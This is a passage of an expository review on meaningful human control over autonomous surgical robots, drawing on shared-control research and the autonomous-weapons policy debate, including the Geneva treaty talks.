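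### Losing the power to stop the robot

A smooth change in a, the weight given to the surgeon's command, can abruptly change what she can do. Suppose the robot is mistakenly driving the instrument towards a vessel at 10 mm/s, and the system accepts surgeon commands of up to 30 mm/s. To hold the tip still by steering against the robot, she must command a speed of 10 × (1 − a)/a mm/s in the opposite direction. When a falls below 0.25, the required speed exceeds 30 mm/s and she can no longer stop the tip by steering.

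| Surgeon's share (a) | Opposing speed she must command | Can she hold the tip still? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 mm/s | Yes |
| 0.3 | 23 mm/s | Yes |
| 0.25 | 30 mm/s | Only just |
| 0.2 | 40 mm/s | No |
| 0.1 | 90 mm/s | No |

When a falls from 0.26 to 0.24, her share barely changes, but she can no longer stop the instrument by steering. A guaranteed minimum share therefore doesn't guarantee control. With the minimum of 0.2 that *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* leaves to the user, this surgeon would have some influence on the instrument but could not keep it from reaching the vessel.

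The surgeon can override the robot, meaning stop, correct or replace its action, at any value of *a* if the designers provide a separate way to do so. For example, she might have a pedal that stops the robot even when it makes every movement itself. If the pedal fails, she loses that power, but *a* stays the same.

Designs also differ in how the user's share of control changes when the human's and robot's commands conflict. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a robot arm that people control with brain signals. When the user's command differs greatly from the robot's, the system increases the user's share so that the user can break away. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) describes a method for wheeled robots that does the reverse. It multiplies the user's share by 1 − (Δ/Δ₀)², where Δ is the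 difference between the two commands and Δ₀ is the largest difference allowed. This factor is 0.75 at half the permitted difference, 0.19 at nine-tenths, and zero at the limit, where the user has no influence.

Both rules have a rationale. A delay can make a remote driver's commands out of date, so a large disagreement may mean that the driver is mistaken. But a surgeon who suddenly pulls away from the planned path may have seen bleeding, and the second rule would take away her control just when she needed it. Anyone assessing a system that blends commands should find out whether a rises or falls when the surgeon and robot disagree.

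Conversely, a person may contribute nothing to the direction of a movement and still be able to stop it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people to grasp objects with a robot arm while the robot's share in choosing the direction varied from 0 to 1. The arm moved only while they pushed a joystick. When the robot's share was 1, their push had no effect on where the arm went, but they could stop it at once by letting go.

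As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths and the participants felt less in control. Their sense of control changed most in the middle of the range and differed little between neighbouring values near the ends. When two settings differed by only 0.1, most participants judged them equal. The participants were not surgeons, and grasping a can is an easy task, but the result suggests that a person may not notice a slow drift in the share. A surgical system that adjusts the share by itself should probably display it.

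The continuum describes well how much the surgeon and the robot each contribute to a single movement, and it is useful for comparing settings of the same machine. But it does not show whether the surgeon can stop the movement, or whether the robot can reduce her share without her approval.

### One axis or several

A single axis also combines different kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), an influential paper on automation in general, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model resembles the IEC method for rating robots, but separates gathering information from interpreting it and has no separate function for monitoring.

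One imaginary robot finds and marks blood vessels on the camera picture, but the surgeon makes every movement. Another cuts along a line the surgeon has drawn but cannot recognise a vessel. Both might fall somewhere in the middle of a single axis, but four separate levels make it clear that the surgeon has to check the first robot's markings and watch where the second one cuts. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine.

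Other researchers start from the relationship between the partners. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* criticises earlier models for dividing the work task by task, mainly in terms of what the machine requires. It develops a framework by the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc, who distinguished cooperation in action, cooperation in planning, and "meta-cooperation", which does not directly concern the current action.

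*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar division and illustrates it with two people carrying a table. Both influence the table's movement at each moment, so they share control of it. A third person who tells them to turn around cooperates with them without touching the table. If all three agreed beforehand where to take it, they also cooperated on the plan. A robot could replace one of the carriers if it sensed obstacles and steered around them, whereas a simple trolley would only help with the weight.

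Flemisch and colleagues distinguish three layers of a task, and a fourth layer for communication about the cooperation itself. All four are present in the bowel-suturing case:

| Layer | What surgeon and robot have to coordinate in the bowel-suturing case |
|---|---|
| Operational | The movement of the needle now |
| Tactical | The position of the next stitch after the tissue has moved |
| Strategic | The overall plan for the join |
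| Communication about the cooperation | Who is in charge of the needle, and when that changes |

The blending formula covers only the first row. While the robot sews, the surgeon's hands are off the controls and a = 0, so she and the robot do not share control of the needle. They can still cooperate in the other three rows, for instance if the robot shows her a corrected stitch before making it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that a robot slow down, stop or hand control back when its confidence falls or its sensor data conflict, a recommendation that belongs in the fourth row.

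According to Flemisch and colleagues, two partners can also share control without cooperating enough, for example if neither can predict what the other will do. A surgeon and a robot pulling the same instrument in different directions would be sharing control in this sense.

These models are a better guide than a single axis to what an assessor should examine, but they come mostly from research on vehicles and other complex machines. Flemisch and colleagues present their account of how shared control relates to cooperation as a working hypothesis. Their account gives no threshold for adequate cooperation in an operating room.

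### When the contributions cannot be separated

All of these descriptions assume that an observer can tell the surgeon's contribution from the robot's. Steil and colleagues (2019), writing from the viewpoints of surgery, robotics, information systems, law and ethics, argue that this is not always possible. They use the term "hybrid action" for action that a team and its machines share so continuously that nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. They say hybrid action does not fit on any scale of autonomy, because such scales treat human and machine as distinct parties that work mostly independently.

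Steil and colleagues' main example is the da Vinci, which most writers put at the bottom of the scale. The manufacturer holds that the surgeon alone is in full control at all times, and the system's certification rests on this. If so, it is clear who did what. They reply that this leaves out most of what happens in the room. Assistance systems can suggest, guide or correct a surgeon's actions continuously over long periods. Software also processes the data the team uses to make decisions, and the team communicates partly through displays. Over time, the surgeon's judgement comes to depend on the machine's output in ways she may not notice.

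They do not think terms such as "shared autonomy" solve the problem, since those still imply two clearly separate parties. They also argue that hospitals should stop treating surgical robots like X-ray machines, which produce images for people to interpret. An advanced robot may need access to a patient's diagnosis and allergies, so they would treat it as a user of the hospital's information system, like a doctor or nurse.

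On the legal side, they doubt whether it is fair to rely on a "human in the loop", since people who work with automation inevitably pay less attention and tend to follow its suggestions. They would prefer to let an injured patient claim against everyone involved collectively, without proving who made the mistake.

Manfredi and colleagues offer a way to keep using the scales. They argue that autonomy in surgery is rarely all or nothing for a whole procedure, and that the existing classifications support giving each task its own level. An assessor who rates each task separately doesn't have to claim that the whole operation divides neatly between human and machine.

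This reply works well for physical functions. Even when surgeon and robot move the same needle, the computer receives two separate commands and can record both, along with the value of a. An investigator can later work out how much the surgeon and robot each contributed to the movement and whether the surgeon tried to resist it.

This kind of description works less well for judgement. Suppose that in the bowel-suturing case, software colours the tissue on the screen according to its blood supply. The surgeon approves the robot's plan partly because the stitches lie in the area marked as healthy, and a nurse who had doubts stays quiet for the same reason. The record would show that the robot proposed the plan and the surgeon approved it, but not whether she would have placed the stitches there without the colours, which she may not know herself.

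Steil and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often surgical teams reach this point. Their objection is strongest where software shapes what the team sees and considers, and much weaker for a robot like ROBODOC, which cuts after the surgeon has checked the plan. To learn how much the surgeon's approval depends on the display in the bowel-suturing case, researchers would have to test surgeons with and without the colours, including some cases in which the colours were wrong.

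## Choosing a criterion of control: the debate on autonomous weapons

To judge whether a surgeon controls a robot, an assessor needs both an account of how the two divide the work and a criterion, a set of conditions that the surgeon's control has to meet. Ficuciello and colleagues took their criterion from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which lawyers, diplomats, engineers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about what a person must know and be able to do to control a machine that kills.

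### A person who only presses a button

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Several are already in service. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radar to destroy, and Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even a landmine arguably fits this definition.

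Opponents doubt that autonomous weapons can tell civilians from combatants, or judge whether an attack would do too much harm for its military value. Many also think it is wrong in itself to let a machine take a life, and fear that nobody could fairly be blamed for an unlawful attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, thought robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who act under fear, anger and the need to protect themselves.

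Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, gave opponents of autonomous weapons a more precise demand. Its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The UK government had already assured parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that Article 36 helped found, the paper called British policy confused and listed the points the government needed to clarify.

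In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control had to be more than pressing a button at a computer's prompt. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

A person who presses a button to attack whenever a light comes on is "in the loop", because no attack happens unless she acts. But she does not know what she is attacking, and nothing she could learn at her post would give her a reason not to press. A switch connected to the light could do her job. Her presence therefore protects nobody, although she can be blamed for the attack.

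Governments that rejected a ban on autonomous weapons were more willing to discuss "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this partly to the phrase being easy to understand and partly to its ambiguity, which allowed opposing sides to accept it. The British defence ministry had defined autonomous weapons as systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent, a standard so demanding that no existing weapon met it. Diplomats could stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins by asking what control people should have over any weapon.

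### Four conditions for control

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, of Article 36, proposed conditions in a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They list four key elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome she wants, the technology and the context of use
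- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

Predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A weapon that reliably finds tanks in an empty desert may behave differently in a town. Transparency means that an operator can use an interface designed for real users, rather than for an ideal user in a laboratory, to find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted as it did. Roff and Moyes also want machines to fail gracefully, so that a broken part does not cause a catastrophe.

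They set no fixed time limit for intervention. Depending on the technology and the possible harm, "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A person has to start the machine while the information she is relying on is still relevant. If the machine then works faster than she can react, another system may have to intervene. This is a considerable concession, because an automatic cut-off can stop a machine only in situations its designers foresaw.

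The person with the button might meet the condition of timely action, because she presses promptly. She fails on information.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements before a weapon is used (in design, testing and training), during its use, and afterwards (in legal accountability). But they insist that a person must also control each attack, which a general does not do merely by approving a campaign. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions for civilians, and they can do so only if they know roughly where and when it will happen. If "attack" covered everything a weapon did while roaming a region for a week, one approval would cover events that nobody had considered. Similarly, a surgeon who approves a stitching plan might not have considered the robot's later corrections.

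### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted a theory to explain why only some kinds of control make a person responsible. They started with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which comes from the philosophy of free will.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, meaning that if she had a strong reason to act differently, she would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Second, the process must be her own, in the sense that she accepts that her decisions affect the world and that other people may judge her for them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail the first condition because she cannot go outside to help a stranger, even when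 she sees every reason to. A brainwashed person may meet the first condition but fail the second, because the reasons she responds to are somebody else's.

This theory does not require humans to be exempt from cause and effect, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see no reason why handing a decision to a machine must always remove human responsibility. They treat the commander, the weapon and the interface between them as parts of one decision-making process, and ask whether that process meets adapted versions of the two conditions.

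They call the adapted version of responding to reasons *tracking*. Part of it comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that there are children near the target, and let M be the system that a commander uses to find out. M tracks P if:

1. were P true, M would indicate that P is true
2. were P false, M would not indicate that P is true.

Both conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct answers does not prove that they hold. The system also has to track the relevant human reasons. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour must change when children appear. A probabilistic system can still qualify, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

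Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that fails this condition. It distinguishes wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it labels a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon with the same flaw could pass every trial on a familiar test range and then attack a school bus because of the road the bus was on.

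The condition of ownership becomes *tracing*. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of a crash, but we trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink before driving. For a machine, tracing requires at least one person among its designers or users who can understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and who can also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

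Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits exactly but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but, for lack of training, overestimate what it can do. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Nobody here does both, so there is a responsibility gap.

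Commanders may find it hard to meet the condition, because a rule that makes them responsible for a weapon's use does not give them the ability to judge everything that use involves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that an enemy could take it over, the training of its operators, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once.

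Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether someone must also decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro thinks that someone must. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets, even if nobody is involved when the weapon strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance and in advance, but they do not trust procedures alone, for the reasons Saxon gives.

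A machine could track the right reasons, and a well-informed person could accept responsibility for it, even if nobody could stop it once it had started. This is an awkward consequence of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's position. But they present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, and do not claim they are sufficient, so an assessor can consistently add Roff and Moyes's demand for timely intervention. The assessor should probably do so wherever a mistake would be irreversible.

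Control does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander might knowingly choose a weapon that cannot spare civilians and use it for an unlawful attack. Both conditions hold, because the weapon does what she wants and she understands it, so she is in control and therefore guilty.

### Three roles and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive what human control should involve from the objections to autonomous weapons. They give the person three roles, each in response to one objection.

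The human operator is a "fail-safe actor" who prevents a malfunction from harming civilians. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would notice immediately.

A human controller acts as an "accountability attractor", ensuring that somebody can answer for a crime. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer might each show that they could not have foreseen it. Some writers propose that the state compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensating victims and punishing criminals serve different purposes, so one cannot replace the other.

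As a "moral agency enactor", the human operator ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This is the most disputed role. Susanne Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a robot that attacks a combatant, just as a lion that hunts is not inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri reduces a decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide to spare him, but a machine that only checks legitimacy cannot make that decision. The argument depends heavily on the act being a killing, and it is harder to say what the role requires of people whose machines are meant to heal.

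In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Amoroso and Tamburrini examine three policies that would apply the same kind of control to every weapon. Under "boxed autonomy", people set the targets, area and period in advance and then leave the weapon alone, but civilians may enter the area after launch. "Denied autonomy" forbids machines to select or attack targets by themselves, which would rule out defences against rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. "Supervised autonomy" lets a person watch the weapon and abort its attacks. Supervision can become a formality if the weapon is much faster than its supervisor, and people are especially prone to trust a machine too much when their only power is to overrule it.

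Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore match the control to the use. They consider what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and then choose from five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. (The numbers do not correspond to the levels of surgical autonomy.)

| Level | Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, by default |
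| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere, by default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people planned in advance; places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person watches and can abort | Purely defensive systems that attack objects, such as Iron Dome |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless the limits on time and place are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

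States would have to agree on each exception to L1 and L2. A weapon that learns its behaviour, operates in a swarm or loiters for hours is less predictable, which is a reason for stricter control.

The British Brimstone missile shows why they allow so little at L5. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a zone the operator has marked. The operator needs good reason to believe the zone contains valid targets, but the missile determines which objects it hits. An early version had only this mode and did not meet the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missiles modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser.

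Their scheme makes explicit that the same amount of autonomy can be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human control. Its practical weakness is that every exception requires international agreement, and states have struggled to reach even more modest agreements.

### The case for certification instead

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks campaigners overrate human control. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for *Technology and Society*, she argues that people in combat have too little time and too much imperfect information to control weapons well. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999,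 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, and the mistake happened partly because of faulty maps and a review that failed to catch it.

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in two layers. Senior people would certify whether, and under what conditions, a target is legitimate. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove, through rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other well-mapped, stationary targets. Weapons that rely on machine learning to recognise moving targets do not come close, but if one ever met the standard, she thinks armed forces would be obliged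 to use it. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Her objection is serious because, like the demand for human control, it is based on protecting people from harm. If a human supervisor increases the harm, it is hard to justify keeping one for the victims' sake.

However, part of the disagreement is about terminology. Roff and Moyes already count design, testing and the choice of where to use a weapon as parts of human control, and Cummings holds that the most meaningful control lies in deciding beforehand what to attack and under what conditions. The remaining dispute is whether someone must also be able to intervene once the weapon is operating.

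Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that someone must supervise the weapon. A machine that outperforms people on average can still do worse in some situations, because machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that human operators misidentify 10 targets in 1,000 and a certified weapon misidentifies 4, of which 3 are blunders like mistaking a turtle for a rifle. A supervisor who catches those 3 leaves only 1, but she may also overrule the weapon when it is right. If she adds fewer than 3 mistakes of her own, the weapon is safer with her. If she adds more, Cummings is right about that weapon. Only tests of the person and the machine together could establish which is true.

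Certification is also difficult because, as Cummings admits, engineers do not yet know how to test learned systems for the errors they will make in unforeseen conditions. She names surgical robots among the technologies that need such tests. Until these tests exist, she too wants people to identify moving targets.

The helicopter accident supports her proposal more than the Belgrade bombing does. It is good evidence that people under pressure misidentify targets. In Belgrade, the bomb went where people had sent it, so certifying the weapon would not have prevented the accident. Certification also doesn't satisfy those who object to machines making decisions about killing, because their objection doesn't depend on how often the machines are wrong.

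### Is the term too vague?

Cummings also calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". Amoroso and Tamburrini support the requirement, but in *Filling the Empty Box* they describe it, as it stood in 2019, as little more than an empty box.

One source of confusion is what the person is supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but that others dropped the words "over individual attacks". Without them, "meaningful human control" might refer to a weapon system as a whole or only to its critical functions. The difference is substantial because an air force may have tested a drone thoroughly and be able to recall it at any time, while nobody knows what it is about to hit.

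Roff and Moyes reply that critics fixate on the word "meaningful", which is only there to show that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary. They accept that it may be hard to specify how much predictability, information or accountability is enough, and they expect politics to influence the answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also leaves room for disagreement, because two people can accept tracking as a condition but disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a weapon meets it.

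The term "meaningful human control" has content, although critics are right that it comes without thresholds. Its conditions exclude the person who presses a button when a light comes on, the commander who misunderstands her weapon, and the supervisor who has no time to react. Courts apply terms that are no more exact, such as "reasonable care", and the meaning of such terms becomes clearer from case to case.

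The accounts also overlap enough to support the usual definition of meaningful human control in terms of information, time, competence, power and answerability. Tracing explains why the same person must be both competent and answerable. Time and power come from Roff and Moyes's condition of timely intervention and from the fail-safe role. Tracking also requires the machine to respond to the facts and reasons that matter to people. How much of each is enough depends on the use, as Amoroso and Tamburrini argue.

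### Where the Geneva talks stand at the end of 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts then took over. In 2019, the member states endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. One states that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, but it does not specify what control a responsible person needs.

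The convention's review conference, held every five years, sent the issue back to the experts in December 2021 when faced with opposition from Russia, the United States and others, as the German magazine Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

The experts had made progress by the next conference, in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), their final report set out "elements for an instrument" that could form the basis of a treaty, and campaigners wanted states to negotiate one within a year. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that the experts had reached consensus on these elements but had not decided whether the instrument should be binding.

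The conference did not decide that either. States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

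Most governments want to go further. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The expert group will now draft an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. For now, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol that says how much control a person must have over them. Because the criterion rests on arguments rather than a settled legal standard, anyone who applies it to another field has to show that each condition makes sense there.

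## Applying the criterion to medical devices

Guglielmo Tamburrini, who wrote with Daniele Amoroso about control over weapons, also worked on the 2019 article in which Ficuciello and colleagues carried the criterion into surgery. Their argument has four steps:

1. Robots have no moral duties.
2. The duties to oversee a robot and to prevent harm therefore fall to people.
3. Yang and colleagues already require, at every level below full autonomy, that the treating physician be "in control to a significant extent".
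4. That phrase does not specify what the physician must know or be able to do. The weapons debate can fill it in, because people there have worked out what separates real control from control in name only.

They take an example from that debate of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. They call the surgical equivalent "perfunctory validation", in which a surgeon approves the robot's actions without enough time or grounds to make an informed judgement and act on it. They use the word "meaningful" to rule this out.

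Vague demands for control are still common. For example, King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026) reports a recommendation that surgeons remain the primary decision-makers. A surgeon might meet that recommendation even by approving every plan within two seconds.

If robots have no duties, some people must have them, but it does not follow that a surgeon must control the robot while it works. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without anyone's approval. People still have duties towards the patient, but they carry them out beforehand and afterwards, by testing the device, setting it up and checking it at follow-up appointments. Ficuciello and colleagues themselves spread the duties among doctors, other staff, hospitals, insurers, engineers and manufacturers.

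A better reason to give the surgeon control during the operation is that she can do something useful with it. Ficuciello and colleagues observe that most of the autonomous robots in keyhole surgery do work that a surgeon could also do, so she can take over if something goes wrong. This reason is weaker for a robot that joins vessels too small for human hands, so design and testing have to provide more of the patient's protection.

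### How far the comparison with weapons holds

A robot that sews bowel and a weapon that selects targets can both injure people, and both may leave a supervisor with too little time and information to do more than approve what the machine proposes. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that how a system presents information can bias its supervisor. A surgeon working from a screen could be biased in the same way.

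Other parts of the weapons debate do not carry over to surgical robots. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses weapons to examine whether it is acceptable to let a machine decide at all, and surgical robots to examine who is responsible when a machine causes harm. This division makes sense because several objections to autonomous weapons depend on their being weapons. Surgical robots will not start an arms race or make it easier for governments to go to war. The objection that it is wrong in itself to let a machine take a life is also much weaker when the machine is used to treat a patient who asked for help.

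Patients also consent to surgery, unlike the targets of weapons. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, consider individual preferences fundamental in medicine, in contrast to the debate on weapons. One patient might accept less supervision in return for a lower risk of a leak, while another might refuse any robot that works without a surgeon's hands on the controls. But consent cannot replace control, because an anaesthetised patient can neither watch the robot nor change her mind, so somebody has to watch it for her.

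The most important difference between surgical robots and weapons is that a surgical robot can badly harm a patient by doing nothing. If it stops halfway through closing the bowel, for example, the bowel is left open. A weapon that doesn't fire usually spares people, although a defence against incoming rockets is an exception.

Ficuciello and colleagues discuss a patient with a bleeding aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. A robot working inside the blood vessels might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could. They consider letting the robot start by default unless the surgeon vetoes it within a few moments. They also consider a more drastic option, "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which the surgeon could not block the robot. This would cover only limited parts of an operation, and they place it between Levels 3 and 4. No robot had it when they wrote. Ficuciello, Hamedani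 and Tamburrini (2024), in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, return to emergencies and microsurgery as areas where preserving control may conflict with helping the patient.

In microsurgery, the conflict is about expertise. A robot that joins tiny vessels could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation, but perhaps only the most experienced surgeons could supervise it properly. If so, strict control would deny the robot's help to the surgeons who need it most. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this problem but do not answer the question.

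They describe the emergency case as giving up meaningful human control, but the surgeon might still have control if tracking and tracing are the only conditions. A surgeon who understood the robot well could decide in advance to let it treat a bleeding artery without interruption, much as a cardiologist does when programming a defibrillator. Control should normally require a chance to intervene, which she would not have, but in a few emergencies waiting for the surgeon could kill the patient.

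Finally, medicine already has rules about who decides, how strong the evidence for a treatment must be, and who is liable for harm. Hille and colleagues argue that these rules set a minimum level of control, which patients and clinicians are entitled to expect. Armed forces have laws and procedures too, so this difference is one of degree. Medicine's ability to measure its results probably matters more in practice. Hospitals can count leaks, and researchers can compare supervised and unsupervised robots on models and animals before anyone tries them on patients.

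The comparison with weapons is therefore a good reason to ask about a surgeon's time, information and understanding, but it does not settle how strict the requirements for each must be. There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants less human control over weapons, but in surgery extra human control can injure patients, so adding it also requires evidence.

### How medical writers use the term

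Hille and colleagues studied what people writing about health mean by meaningful human control. They searched five databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar, for texts published up to September 2021 that contained the phrase and a health-related word. This produced 583 records. They also searched a collection of 84 ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence. After they removed duplicates, texts they could not access and texts that mentioned health only as an example, 42 records remained.

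They then marked the passages about meaningful human control, 168 in all, and sorted what each one said under nine headings. These were the most common answers under six of them:

| Heading | Most common answers, with number of passages |
|---|---|
| Who makes control possible | Designers (19), legislators (6), researchers (4) |
| Who exercises control | Clinicians (25), patients (5), designers (4) |
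| Its purpose | Keeping to ethical or legal norms (23), assigning responsibility (22) |
| Its conditions | Tracing (17), being informed (13), tracking (12) |
| When it applies | To future events (12), continuously (8), in retrospect (3) |
| Who checks that it exists | Executive authorities (2) |

These numbers are small because most passages did not address the question. Depending on the heading, 103 to 161 of the 168 passages (61% to 96%) left it unspecified. Two-thirds of the records devoted only one or two paragraphs to the concept. Tracking and tracing appeared in only 8 of the 42 records, although the writers who discussed conditions agreed that these two were central.

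Hille and colleagues name the article by Ficuciello and colleagues as one of the few exceptions to this superficial treatment. But even that article does not settle who should check, after something goes wrong, whether the surgeon met her duties.

Because the review searched for the phrase "meaningful human control", it would have included a paper that used the phrase once in passing, but missed a careful study of how surgeons supervise robots if the study never used the phrase. The results therefore show how loosely people had been using the phrase, not how well hospitals control their devices. The search also ended in 2021, before *Many roads lead to Rome* (2022), an interview study with physicians, discussed tracking and tracing in connection with software that supports clinical decisions.

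Hille and colleagues warn of two gaps. The "theoretical gap" is that people treat meaningful human control as a finished concept, although nobody has worked out what it requires in particular health settings, each with its own values and rules. The "labelling gap" arises when people use the term to signal that a device is acceptable. A device can be under meaningful human control and still be the wrong one to use. For example, if a bowel-suturing robot caused twice as many leaks as sewing by hand, excellent supervision would not justify choosing it.

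They propose dividing the work into enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it, and repeating all three as people learn from experience. In the bowel-suturing case, the manufacturer might enable control by designing a display that shows each correction, and the hospital by training the surgeon. The surgeon exercises control during the operation. Afterwards, a hospital committee might evaluate it by reviewing recordings. If the committee found that surgeons often miss large corrections, the manufacturer would have to change the display.

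This division also affects what the surgeon is responsible for. Responsibility for an outcome is usually thought to require control over it. Hille and colleagues add that clinicians are also responsible for ensuring that there is control. If the screen is faulty before the robot starts, the surgeon should refuse to start it, and if she starts it anyway, she cannot later use the faulty screen as an excuse. Their proposal is useful for finding neglected jobs, especially evaluation, but it does not establish how much control is enough.

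### A framework for any autonomous system

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to turn the concept into a procedure that engineers could apply to any autonomous system. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, derives nine principles from work on weapons, automated driving, healthcare and related ideas. They include tracking and tracing, a clear division of roles between user and machine, and the involvement of everyone with a stake in the system. Another is redundancy, a backup in case something fails, which Calvert adds because earlier theories of meaningful human control left it out. For the bowel-suturing robot, the backup might be a second surgeon ready to finish the join by hand.

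The framework arranges the people and organisations involved by how close they are to the machine:

- the machine, its user and any remote supervisor
- the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the machine works
- governments, regulators and society.

Control can improve when the surgeon gains experience with the robot, or when someone further from the operation changes the system, for instance by updating its software or retraining its users. An assessor should consider how these interact. For example, a surgeon may have learned from fifty operations when the robot tends to misplace a stitch, and a software update could make that knowledge out of date.

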